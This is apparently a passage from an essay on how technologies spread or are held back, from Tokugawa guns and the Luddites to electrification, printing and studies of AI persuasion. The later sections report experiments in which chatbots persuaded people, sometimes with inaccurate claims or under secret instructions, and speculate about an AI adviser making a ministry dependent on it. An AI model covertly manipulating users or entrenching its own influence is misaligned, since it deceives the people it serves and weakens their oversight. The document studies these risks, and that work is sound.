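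Historians of Japan have largely rejected the claim that the country gave up guns. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) collects their evidence from local records. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. In the mountain villages of Shiiba, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 by 1836. Villagers used them to hunt and to keep boar and deer away from their crops. A 1588 order to disarm the peasants mentioned guns, but in practice it mainly restricted who could carry swords, which marked a man's class.

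Gun-making did decline in Japan. The Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that Ieyasu founded in 1603, tightly restricted it, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from the Japanese government ministry MLIT. The blogger lupusyonderboy, in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, gives eighteenth-century figures so low that 32 years of production would not have armed the 10,000 gunners at one battle in 1575. But Japan was at peace, so its lords had little need for new guns. For much the same reason, a reviewer in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *a giant step back* (1979) doubted that an oddity from a peaceful and closed country could show that technology is controllable.

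The Japanese kept their guns and largely stopped improving them. This did the shogunate little harm until 1853, when American warships arrived in Tokyo Bay and showed how far behind Japan had fallen. Japan now had to adopt the new technology and began to modernise, but the shogunate still fell in 1868. The new rulers left much of industry to a few wealthy families close to the government, which let them industrialise without creating a strong rival. Acemoglu and Robinson see Japan's industrialisation as a response to foreign danger, and it is one of the better cases for their model.

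### The Luddites

The English textile workers who called themselves Luddites had no power to forbid machines, as a sultan or a shogun did, so they broke them. In the Midlands, stocking knitters attacked frames on which employers used untrained workers to make cheap, poor-quality goods. Many of those frames were of an old design, and the dispute was mostly about wages and standards. In Yorkshire, machines threatened the work of croppers, who finished woollen cloth by raising its surface and trimming it with heavy hand shears. This was skilled work, but machines could now do both jobs with much less labour.

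The croppers first asked Parliament to enforce a sixteenth-century statute that banned the gig mill, a machine for raising the surface of cloth. Parliament instead suspended the old rules in 1803 and repealed them in 1809. The large-scale attacks began only after that. In 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. The authorities in York hanged 17 men the following January.

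The landowners in Parliament did not work in textiles, and they feared disorder more than factories. Employers could argue that business would go elsewhere if they did not adopt the new machines. The historian E. P. Thompson reports that the number of gig mills in Yorkshire rose from 5 in 1806 to 72 in 1817, when more than three-quarters of the croppers had too little work or none.

Some of the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in 1830 were also hanged, and hundreds were transported to Australia, but they had more success than the croppers in stopping the machines' use. Some magistrates in Norfolk advised farmers to stop using them. The machines took away winter work, which raised the local taxes that landowners and farmers paid to support the unemployed, and many farmers saved little by using them. In parts of southern England, threshing machines remained uncommon for years.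 The labourers had no more votes than the croppers, but powerful local people had much less to lose by giving way to them.

### Valuable technologies that people held back

People don't always adopt technologies that offer economic rewards. AI Impacts has collected cases in which people held back from a technology despite strong apparent reasons to use it. They include nuclear power, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and geoengineering, which would alter the climate to limit global warming.

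Katja Grace gave a longer list of such cases in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators prevented human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. In the mid-1970s, biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had agreed on safety rules. Almost nobody has tried to clone a person. When a Chinese scientist edited the genes of embryos that became babies, a Chinese court sent him to prison. Grace finds human genetic engineering especially interesting because many countries avoid it without an enforced treaty, even though it might make them more competitive.

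She was replying to people who worried about AI but thought any attempt to slow it was hopeless. Her examples refute the claim that nobody can hold back a profitable technology. They don't show how often people succeed in holding one back, because AI Impacts looked for cases of restraint and did not count the valuable technologies that spread without much opposition.

Critics also object that the incentives to build AI are stronger. A country that edited its citizens' genes would wait twenty years for any advantage, whereas a company with better AI can win customers within months. Armies also don't fear being defeated by a rival that clones people. Nuclear power is closer to AI in economic value, but many countries did not hold back from using it. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power and China continues to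 build. High construction costs also put off investors who had no objection to the technology.

Grace answers that people exaggerate how much AI resembles an arms race. If winning the race is likely to produce an AI that nobody can control, a country has a selfish reason to stay out. But a government that thinks this danger is small will still want to be first. She also points out that slowing AI doesn't require a worldwide ban. Extra safety tests, stricter liability or a shortage of willing researchers could each add some delay.

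Her argument is strongest when the aim is to delay AI by a few years or to prevent particular uses of it, as some governments already do. It gives less reason to expect that rival countries would all hold back from a technology that made their economies and armies much stronger.

### When resistance lasted

Restraint tends to last longer when only a few suppliers can provide the technology. Inspectors can look for nuclear weapons programmes partly because enriching uranium takes large, specialised plants. Maori tribes, by contrast, could buy muskets from almost any passing trader. Training the most capable AI is more like enriching uranium, since it requires huge data centres and advanced chips from a few factories. Once a company releases a model for anyone to download, a government has far more people to watch.

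Weak competition from outside matters at least as much. Japan could neglect its guns for two centuries because no foreign army threatened it, and Russia's tsars could make do with very few railways until they lost a war. Competition within a country also makes technology harder to block, as the croppers found when they lost business to mills that used machines. AI would be hard to block for the same reason, because several companies and at least two great powers are competing to lead. An agreement between them would help only if each could check that the others were keeping to it.

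Visible harm also makes restrictions easier to defend. Within months of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government decided to close its reactors. Biologists, by contrast, relaxed many of their rules on combining DNA after years without a disaster. But the people who see the harm must have influence over the decision. Everyone in the croppers' villages could see their poverty, yet Parliament still sided with the mill owners.

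A cyberattack or a fatal accident involving AI could cause this kind of visible harm. A finance ministry's slow loss of its own expertise would be much harder to notice, because its forecasts would still arrive on time and might even improve.

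## Measurements of how fast technologies spread

Factories in the United States took about 45 years to switch to electric motors, even though no ruler blocked the change. A similar delay would limit how quickly AI could gain influence, since a system has little influence over an office that doesn't use it. It would also give people time to notice problems. Economists have measured such delays for dozens of technologies.

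### Adoption lags

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated how long 15 technologies, such as steamships, telephones and the internet, took to reach each of 166 countries after being invented. This delay, called the *adoption lag*, averaged 45 years. Differences in the lag account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

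Comin and Hobijn didn't look up the date of first use. They inferred the lag from how fast use was growing later on, with a curve that in simplified form is

y = a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D)

Here y is the logarithm of the amount of use in year t, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. Increasing a raises use in every year, b is a steady trend, and c sets the strength of the early growth. The last term rises steeply at first and then flattens. If c is 1, that term raises use by about 10% a year when the technology has been in a country for ten years, but by only about 2% a year after fifty years. So if use in a country is still rising steeply, the technology probably arrived late, even if people there now use a lot of it.

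In a 2008 draft, Comin and Hobijn apply this method to steam and motor ships, measuring lags from a 1788 American steamboat patent. The estimated adoption dates are 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. Japan had steamships in the 1850s, so the lag measures something other than first use. The Japanese estimate is also poor because the curve does not account for the destruction of the merchant fleet in the Second World War. The method produced no usable estimate for about a third of the country and technology pairs.

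In the draft, a technology invented ten years later took 4.3 fewer years to reach a country, on average. This trend began long before computers. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a study by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the data to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years.

| Technology | Start of the count | Average lag in years |
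|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Solar power | First silicon solar cell, 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | General Motors prototype, 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | Commercial launch in Norway, 2009 | 2 |

Part of the speed-up comes from the choice of starting date. The count for solar power starts with a laboratory invention, while the count for 4G starts with a product on sale and includes everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. Electric cars were common on American streets in 1900, long before the 1973 prototype. AI has been spreading for 70 years if the count starts with the 1956 workshop that gave the field its name, or for four years if it starts with the release of ChatGPT.

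These averages aren't skewed by famous cases like that of Cortés, but they do have a selection bias, because the researchers chose major technologies that eventually spread. Including inventions that never caught on would make the typical wait longer.

A technology can also arrive in a country without being widely used there. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that over two centuries, the gap between rich and poor countries in when technologies arrived narrowed, while the gap in how much people used them after arrival widened. Fink and colleagues estimated that, across all 31 technologies, the intensity of use in developing economies was about 53% of that in advanced ones.

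### Why factories took so long to electrify

Electric motors first drove factory machinery in the mid-1880s. In 1900 they still supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power (Pethokoukis, 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*). By 1929 they made up about 78% of factories' mechanical power capacity (Devine, 1983).

The economic historian Paul David used this history in 1990 to explain why computers had raised productivity so little. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Many owners first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. The large gains came later, when each machine got its own motor, an arrangement called *unit drive*. Engineers could then line the machines up in the order in which materials passed through them, put them in light single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the rest.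 David argued that owners waited because their old plants still worked and replacing them wasn't profitable. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design the new factories, industry by industry.

David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, show that for about three decades American manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital that went into it, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. Electricity was only one of the causes. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real hourly wages were 50% to 70% higher than ten years before, which gave employers a strong reason to save labour. Power from the regional utilities had also become cheaper.

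National figures can't separate these causes, but records of individual factories can help. For *Gains from factory electrification*, Damron (2025) collected such records from North Carolina, where the share of cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Damron followed the same mills over time and found that mills that electrified raised their output and productivity relative to those that didn't. Extra machinery and energy explain little of the rise in output per worker. This fits David's emphasis on reorganisation, although the records don't describe how each mill arranged its machines.

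Damron also found that mills using water power switched to electricity later than those using steam, which suggests that money already spent on the old system held them back. Factories owned by individuals or partnerships switched later than those owned by corporations, probably because their owners found it harder to raise money. Being near a hydroelectric plant helped only within about 30 km, so factories farther away had to wait for the grid. Average wages rose in the factories that electrified, but the best-paid workers gained most and labour's share of output fell.

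A finance ministry that gives every official a chatbot but keeps the same forms, committees and deadlines is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with one large electric motor and changed nothing else. It may gain very little, and it could easily remove the chatbots because its procedures would still work without them. Most of the benefit comes from reorganising work around the new technology, which also creates most of the dependence on it.

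### Printing and the growth of cities

Printing spread across Europe much faster than electric motors spread through American factories. Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450. By 1500, printers had worked in 205 cities and the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, asked whether those cities prospered more than others. Few records of city incomes survive, so he used population growth as a sign of prosperity.

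His basic comparison allows for a city's size, its location, and whether it had a university or was a capital. Between 1500 and 1600, cities with an early press grew by 0.19 log points more than similar cities without one, enough to make them about 21% larger by 1600. They had shown no clear advantage in the century before. Like the electric motor, the press helped most where people had a use for what it made possible. Most of the gain went to ports, where merchants could use printed manuals on arithmetic, currency conversion and bookkeeping. The gain in inland cities was small and may have been due to chance.

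Dittmar's best-known estimate of the growth advantage is much larger, at 60%. He used distance from Mainz as an *instrumental variable*, something that affects whether a city got a press but shouldn't affect its growth in any other way. In *Rethinking “Distance From”*, Zhao (2023) ran tests in which distance should have made no difference, but it often appeared to matter. The smaller estimate is therefore safer, though it doesn't rule out that printers picked cities that were about to thrive.

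Printing spread quickly partly because hardly anyone opposed it. Dittmar writes in a summary for VoxEU that printing fell outside the existing guilds' rules, and that scribes, princes and the Church did not resist it. By contrast, Muslims in the Ottoman Empire had no press that printed in Turkish until 1727.

### Technical books in Meiji Japan

A country can buy foreign machines without learning how to build, repair or improve them. In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (2024), Réka Juhász, Shogo Sakabe and David Weinstein argue that many countries lacked technical books in a language their people could read. They counted technical books by language and used the text of British patents to work out which industries had the most to gain from new technology.

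In the late nineteenth century, only countries and colonies with access to written technical knowledge became relatively better at the industries that could benefit from patents. Japan is the best test because it went from lacking this access to having it. After taking power in 1868, the Meiji government sponsored translations on a huge scale, and translators had to invent Japanese words for many of the things they described. Japan's industries began to shift only once Japanese readers had access to about as much technical knowledge as German readers had in 1870.

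The government was also building railways, schools and banks in these years, so the timing doesn't prove that books were the decisive cause. But the estimates of adoption lags confirm that Japan became faster at adopting new technologies. Comin and Hobijn found that Japan adopted steamships about as late as Latin America did. It adopted other nineteenth-century inventions about as fast as other industrial countries, and twentieth-century ones faster than most. Its income per person rose from 42% of the average for today's rich countries in 1870 to 56% in 1920.

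The Meiji government absorbed foreign expertise on a national scale. It hired hundreds of foreign engineers and teachers and replaced them as Japanese graduates became available. Translated manuals allowed it to dismiss the foreigners without losing what they knew. A ministry could learn from AI in the same way, since a good model will explain its method to any official who asks. But most offices buy AI so that their staff don't have to learn the method, which leaves nobody able to take over from it.

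### Whether institutions set the pace

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains more power from spreading a *general-purpose technology*, one with uses across the economy, than from inventing it first or dominating the newest industry. Germany led the world in chemicals before 1914, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States, but American firms then put computers to wider use. Ding attributes such successes largely to training many ordinary engineers.

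On this view, a country with slightly worse AI models could gain more than its rival if its hospitals, factories and tax offices were better at using them. Ding has only three industrial revolutions to study, and each took decades. His theory is about which country becomes richest and most powerful in the long run, so it gives little reassurance about a group that needs a secret lead of a few months to stage a coup.

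*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, applies similar reasoning to AI. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the changes that people, firms and laws must make before those products have large effects. The methods can improve within months, but the institutional changes take decades. Hospitals and courts have good reason to change slowly, because their mistakes hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people will largely decide how much power AI gets, and that more and more jobs will consist of supervising it.

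The essay came out before AI could finish a week's worth of human work, but better models don't refute its argument that institutions change slowly. Its weak point is the assumption that institutions will use the time this gives them well. Institutions are most cautious where a mistake is obvious and somebody is liable for it. The finance ministry had no patients at risk and no regulator to satisfy, and it gave up its own forecasters because the system was usually right.

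Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans also emphasize institutions in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, which likens the models to markets and bureaucracies rather than agents. They point out that a price or an official statistic summarizes what millions of people know but always leaves something out. Before 2008, central banks relied on a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the financial crisis was building. An official who reads only an AI's summary of the economy could miss something important in the same way, even if the AI has no goals.

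Farrell and his co-authors claim that larger models won't become agents. Today's AI agents are evidence against that claim, but the paper's account of institutions has held up better. Print eventually got editors and libel laws, and banking got deposit insurance, but only because people fought for these protections. Farrell and his co-authors also worry that the few companies that own the models could keep most of the benefits. A market can change what everyone does without having goals, but nobody owns a whole market the way a company owns a model.

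### How widely people use AI

Four years after the release of ChatGPT, more than a billion people use AI, or at least one person in eight. No technology in the table above reached so many people so quickly. But that number includes people who use AI only once a month for a minor task, such as finding a recipe.

Many more Americans have tried generative AI than use it regularly. In surveys by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, about 55% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by August 2025, but workers spent about 6% of their working hours using it. At the end of that year, the polling company Gallup found that about one in eight American employees used AI at work every day and about half never used it at work.

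Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on the survey question. The consulting firm McKinsey reported in late 2025 that 88% of the organisations it surveyed regularly used AI in at least one part of their business. The United States Census Bureau, which also surveys very small firms, found that about 10% used AI that autumn when it asked about producing goods or services, and nearly twice as many after it began asking about any business function. In an earlier McKinsey survey, only 21% of the organisations that used generative AI had fundamentally redesigned any of their workflows.

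Governments publish less about their use of AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the American federal government, counted 571 uses of AI at 11 agencies in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. These counts don't measure importance, since a tool that transcribes meetings and a system that decides whose tax return to audit would each count as one use. The Pentagon's January 2026 plan would put leading models on all its networks, but that access may not lead to regular use.

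These surveys are at least a year old, and the shares have probably risen since. The best evidence of reorganised work in 2026 comes from the AI companies. AI writes three-quarters of Google's new code and leads a quarter of Anthropic's research, so engineers there are doing a different job from the one they had two years ago. If other industries change at anything like that speed, the history of the electric motor will be a poor guide to how AI spreads. But software firms can test code automatically and employ people who know AI well, so reorganising work around AI is probably easiest for them.

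### Whether AI could shorten the lag

AI might spread faster than earlier technologies because it can do part of the adapting itself. People had to redesign factories to suit motors, but an AI agent can write the program that connects it to an old tax database, draft new procedures and train the staff who will follow them. Japan's translators needed decades for work that a model could now do in days. AI also runs on computers that most offices already have, so they don't have to wait for new buildings.

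How much time AI saves depends on what causes the delay. Suppose an institution would normally need 20 years to reorganise, 12 of them for technical work and training and 8 for new laws, union agreements and the expiry of old contracts. If AI makes the technical work and training ten times as fast, the total falls to 9.2 years. If it makes them a hundred times as fast, the total is still about 8.1 years, because the other 8 years are unchanged.

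Competition could also shorten those years. A new firm has no old procedures to replace, and it can take customers from firms that are slow to change. Governments rarely face this kind of competition, but a foreign threat can also push them to change, as it did in Russia after the Crimean War. So AI will probably spread faster than electricity did, but unevenly, with new firms and armies facing foreign threats adopting it sooner than courts and schools.

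People learn less about a new system when AI does the adapting, and no estimate of the lag measures this loss. The engineers who redesigned American factories came to understand them. A ministry whose AI rewrites its procedures may reorganise in a year and have nobody who knows how the new ones work. People would have less time to notice mistakes, and the ministry would find it harder to return to its old procedures.

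### Adoption and control

Adoption rates don't measure control. Two governments could each have 60% of their officials using AI, but in one the officials use several suppliers and can still do the work themselves, while in the other they all use a single system that nobody could replace. The rate also counts every official equally, although the one who drafts the budget matters more than a hundred who summarise meetings. A company that kept its most capable model for a few executives would add almost nothing to the adoption figures, but it would pose the danger that Forethought describes.

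Printing shows that the spread of a technology can reveal little about who will gain from it. In 1500 the Church had no obvious reason to fear the press, since printers produced its prayer books and the indulgences it sold. After 1517, Martin Luther and his followers used presses to attack the Church, and cities that had adopted printing early were more likely to turn Protestant. The Church lost control of religion in much of northern Europe to people who had played little part in the first decades of printing.

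The spread of electric motors also gave utilities influence over factories, which a count of motors doesn't measure. A factory with its own steam engine depended only on its coal merchant, but one that switched to the grid depended on a utility. By 1932, eight holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of the privately owned electricity business in the United States. Congress passed a law in 1935 that broke up many of these companies. It could do so because the utilities, despite their importance, had no army and could not leave the country.

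## Experiments on AI persuasion and advice

Experiments can show how many people made a different decision because of AI, which surveys of AI users can't. Researchers choose at random who talks to a persuasive AI, then compare their opinions with those of people who talked to an AI about something unrelated.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them of one side, and then rated their agreement again. The most persuasive version of OpenAI's GPT-4o raised agreement by 11.8 points compared with a control group that had no such conversation. In a follow-up a month after the first experiment, 36%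 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point on average in these experiments, though many people worry that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. They found conversation no better than a generic message either, but Hackenburg and colleagues, with a far larger sample, found it 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word text.

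Bigger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Later training mattered more, as two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by about three points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as an older version of GPT-4o. Persuasive AI is therefore unlikely to stay limited to a few rich laboratories.

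The most persuasive instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which worked better than storytelling, moral appeals or simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. But the more claims a model made, the less accurate they tended to be. When the newer GPT-4o followed this instruction, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims seem to be a by-product of this approach rather than the reason it worked, because telling a model to invent facts made it no more persuasive. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction, the effect was about 16 points and nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

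### What a few points mean in an election

Opinions on a policy may be easier to change than a choice between two famous politicians. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested this during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, 2,306 people said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris and then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of them. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the chatbots slightly strengthened the views of people who already agreed with them and had a larger effect on those who disagreed.

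The chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale. Particle.news' *Peer reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads* puts this at about four times the effect of a typical advert, and reports shifts of around ten points among opposition voters in Canada and Poland. Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the results don't depend on hiding its purpose.

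A four-point shift is barely noticeable in one person, and its effect on an election depends on how many people were near the middle. Someone whose rating of a candidate rises from 48 to 52 may switch their vote, but someone who goes from 20 to 24 will still vote for the other candidate. The four points are also an average, so everyone could have moved by four points, or one person in ten by forty and the rest not at all.

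Suppose ten million people vote, a campaign gets 2% of them to talk to its chatbot, and 4% of those people change their vote. The campaign gains 8,000 votes, or 0.08% of the total. If only a third of the effect lasts until election day, it gains about 2,700. That would not change the result of most elections, but George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. If every voter talked to the chatbot and changed their vote at the same rate, the campaign would gain 400,000 votes. Getting people to talk to the chatbot therefore matters at least as much as making it persuasive.

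### AI against skilled human persuaders

Campaigns already employ people to change minds, so AI adds more if it persuades better than they do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, which are newer than those in the 2025 experiments but older than GPT-6 Astra. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, except for the first group in the table, whose best members got £10. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table gives shifts in points on a 100-point scale, relative to the shift after a chat about a neutral topic.

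| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Eight hours of paid research and some practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
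| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | A further eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human did better than the AI average. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

The debaters took a minute and a half to write each message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers slowed the AI down and made it write messages of human length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its lead therefore seems to come mostly from the amount of information it can supply, which would be less of an advantage in a speech or a face-to-face negotiation. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Whether they felt a partner had lied was almost unrelated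 to how much of what the partner told them was inaccurate.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### From opinions to actions

The same researchers then tested whether AI could raise money. Canvassers from a British firm that had spent seven years fundraising for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI by about 21 pence. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

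In a larger pair of experiments, AI models encouraged 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*). To sign, participants had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

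The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most petition signatures. Of eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue changed opinions the most and was the least effective at getting people to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An AI could therefore help a movement by getting its existing supporters to act, and a survey of opinions would miss most of that influence. But signing a petition or giving away a few pence asks much less of people than joining a strike or a coup.

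### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All of these studies paid people to discuss a subject the researchers had chosen. A company trying to influence its users secretly would have to wait for them to raise the subject, or risk them noticing if the chatbot raised it. To test this, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built an AI assistant and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. Participants had four weeks to get used to the assistant, then used it for eight more. During those eight weeks, it argued against some randomly chosen users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever this fit naturally into the conversation.

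After eight weeks, these users had moved by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Another group used an ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved them by 0.49 points. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question as an imaginary referendum. The open conversation would have raised the vote for the assigned side by 21 percentage points, and the covert campaign by about one point, though the true figure for the campaign could easily be zero.

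The main difficulty was finding occasions to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the users had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the assistant's home page, and by the end 60% had. But people who had more conversations that mentioned basic income didn't change their minds more, probably because a couple of sentences in a chat about something else aren't very persuasive. Users also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it.

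A smaller test within the same study is less reassuring. In the third week, before the main test began, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with the assistant. For some users, the assistant had secret instructions to take a positive view of social media. These conversations had about half the effect of the open conversation about basic income, and about 60% of that effect remained three weeks later. Covert persuasion can work when the conversation is already about the relevant subject. A ministry that asks an AI about the budget every day gives it opportunities to persuade that were missing from ordinary chats.

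The assistant's instructions were deliberately mild, and its developers had not trained it to persuade. A company willing to accept a higher risk of detection could probably influence opinions more. But the researchers chose basic income because few people have firm opinions about it, and they expect the effects would be smaller in a heated election.

### Following advice on health, money and work

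An AI can also influence people who have asked it what to do. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the first group said they had followed its advice, as did 59.5% of the control group, but nobody checked what either group had done. People reported following even high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time. In the long run, the people who discussed a personal problem were no better off than those who discussed hobbies.

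For *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues asked 400 South Korean employees in 2024 to divide an imaginary pension among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on how the investments performed. Each employee then saw one of two AI recommendations, one riskier than the other, and could revise their choice. About 37% of the difference between the recommendations appeared in the final portfolios. If the riskier recommendation had put 30 percentage points more into risky products, for example, people who saw it would have ended up with about 11 points more in those products than people who saw the other.

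Four-fifths of the participants changed something, typically moving about halfway towards the advice. Even so, the level of risk they took on depended on which of two AI models had produced the advice, although both models used the same information. A short explanation of the recommendation made no detectable difference. However, *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly.

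In another experiment, advice had no clear effect on how much people chose to donate. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person, and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI as much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers. Yet average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

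The AI had mostly agreed with the people it was advising. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. But the amounts it suggested in conversation averaged about £37, almost the same as the human advisers suggested. This helps explain why an AI instructed to raise money did so well with Save the Children, while an AI that only gave advice changed so little. It also means that trust in an AI is a poor measure of its influence, since people may trust it because it tells them what they wanted to hear.

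Professionals have more knowledge to help them resist bad advice, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reviews studies in which clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they had strongly disagreed with it. Radiologists in another study rated advice lower when it was labelled as AI, but relied on it just as much. Similarly, an official who complains about the ministry's AI may still use its figures.

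### Writing with a slanted assistant

Officials also use AI to help them write, and its suggestions can affect a writer's opinions. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others saw suggested text from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue for one side. According to *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023), people with the slanted assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it, and were also more likely to express the same opinion in a survey afterwards.

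The participants might only have been adjusting their answers to match what they had just written. A larger study in 2026, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, makes this less likely. It had 2,582 participants and covered topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that opinions moved about half a point towards the AI's side on a five-point scale, even among people who didn't accept its suggestions. Most participants thought the suggestions were reasonable, and warnings about bias hardly reduced the shift. Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026) explains that in one of the two experiments, the researchers had recorded people's views weeks earlier, so they could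 see how each person's views changed.

An effect of half a point is about as large as that of the openly persuasive conversation about basic income. A writing assistant doesn't have to wait for a chance to raise the subject, because the writer has already chosen it. It also doesn't need a deliberate slant to influence the writer. *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out that any assistant has to choose which arguments and examples to suggest. But both experiments measured opinions after a single writing task, so the effect may have faded within days.

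### Leaders and long plans

The participants in these experiments were mostly members of the public who were paid to take part, and none was a president or general deciding whether to trust an adviser. Leaders may be harder to persuade because they are used to people trying to manipulate them and have staff who check what they hear. But they are also busy and have to rely on summaries, which may make them easier to persuade. An average over thousands of participants can't show which of these effects is stronger for a particular leader.

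None of the AI systems pursued a plan of its own over months, either. The assistant in the eight-week study followed a fixed instruction to mention basic income at most once in a relevant conversation. It didn't first make itself indispensable, as the adviser in Oberman's model does, or wait until the user was angry with a colleague. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about a system that learns from each failure with the same person and adjusts its approach. An ethics committee would be unlikely to let researchers use such a system to deceive a real minister for a year.

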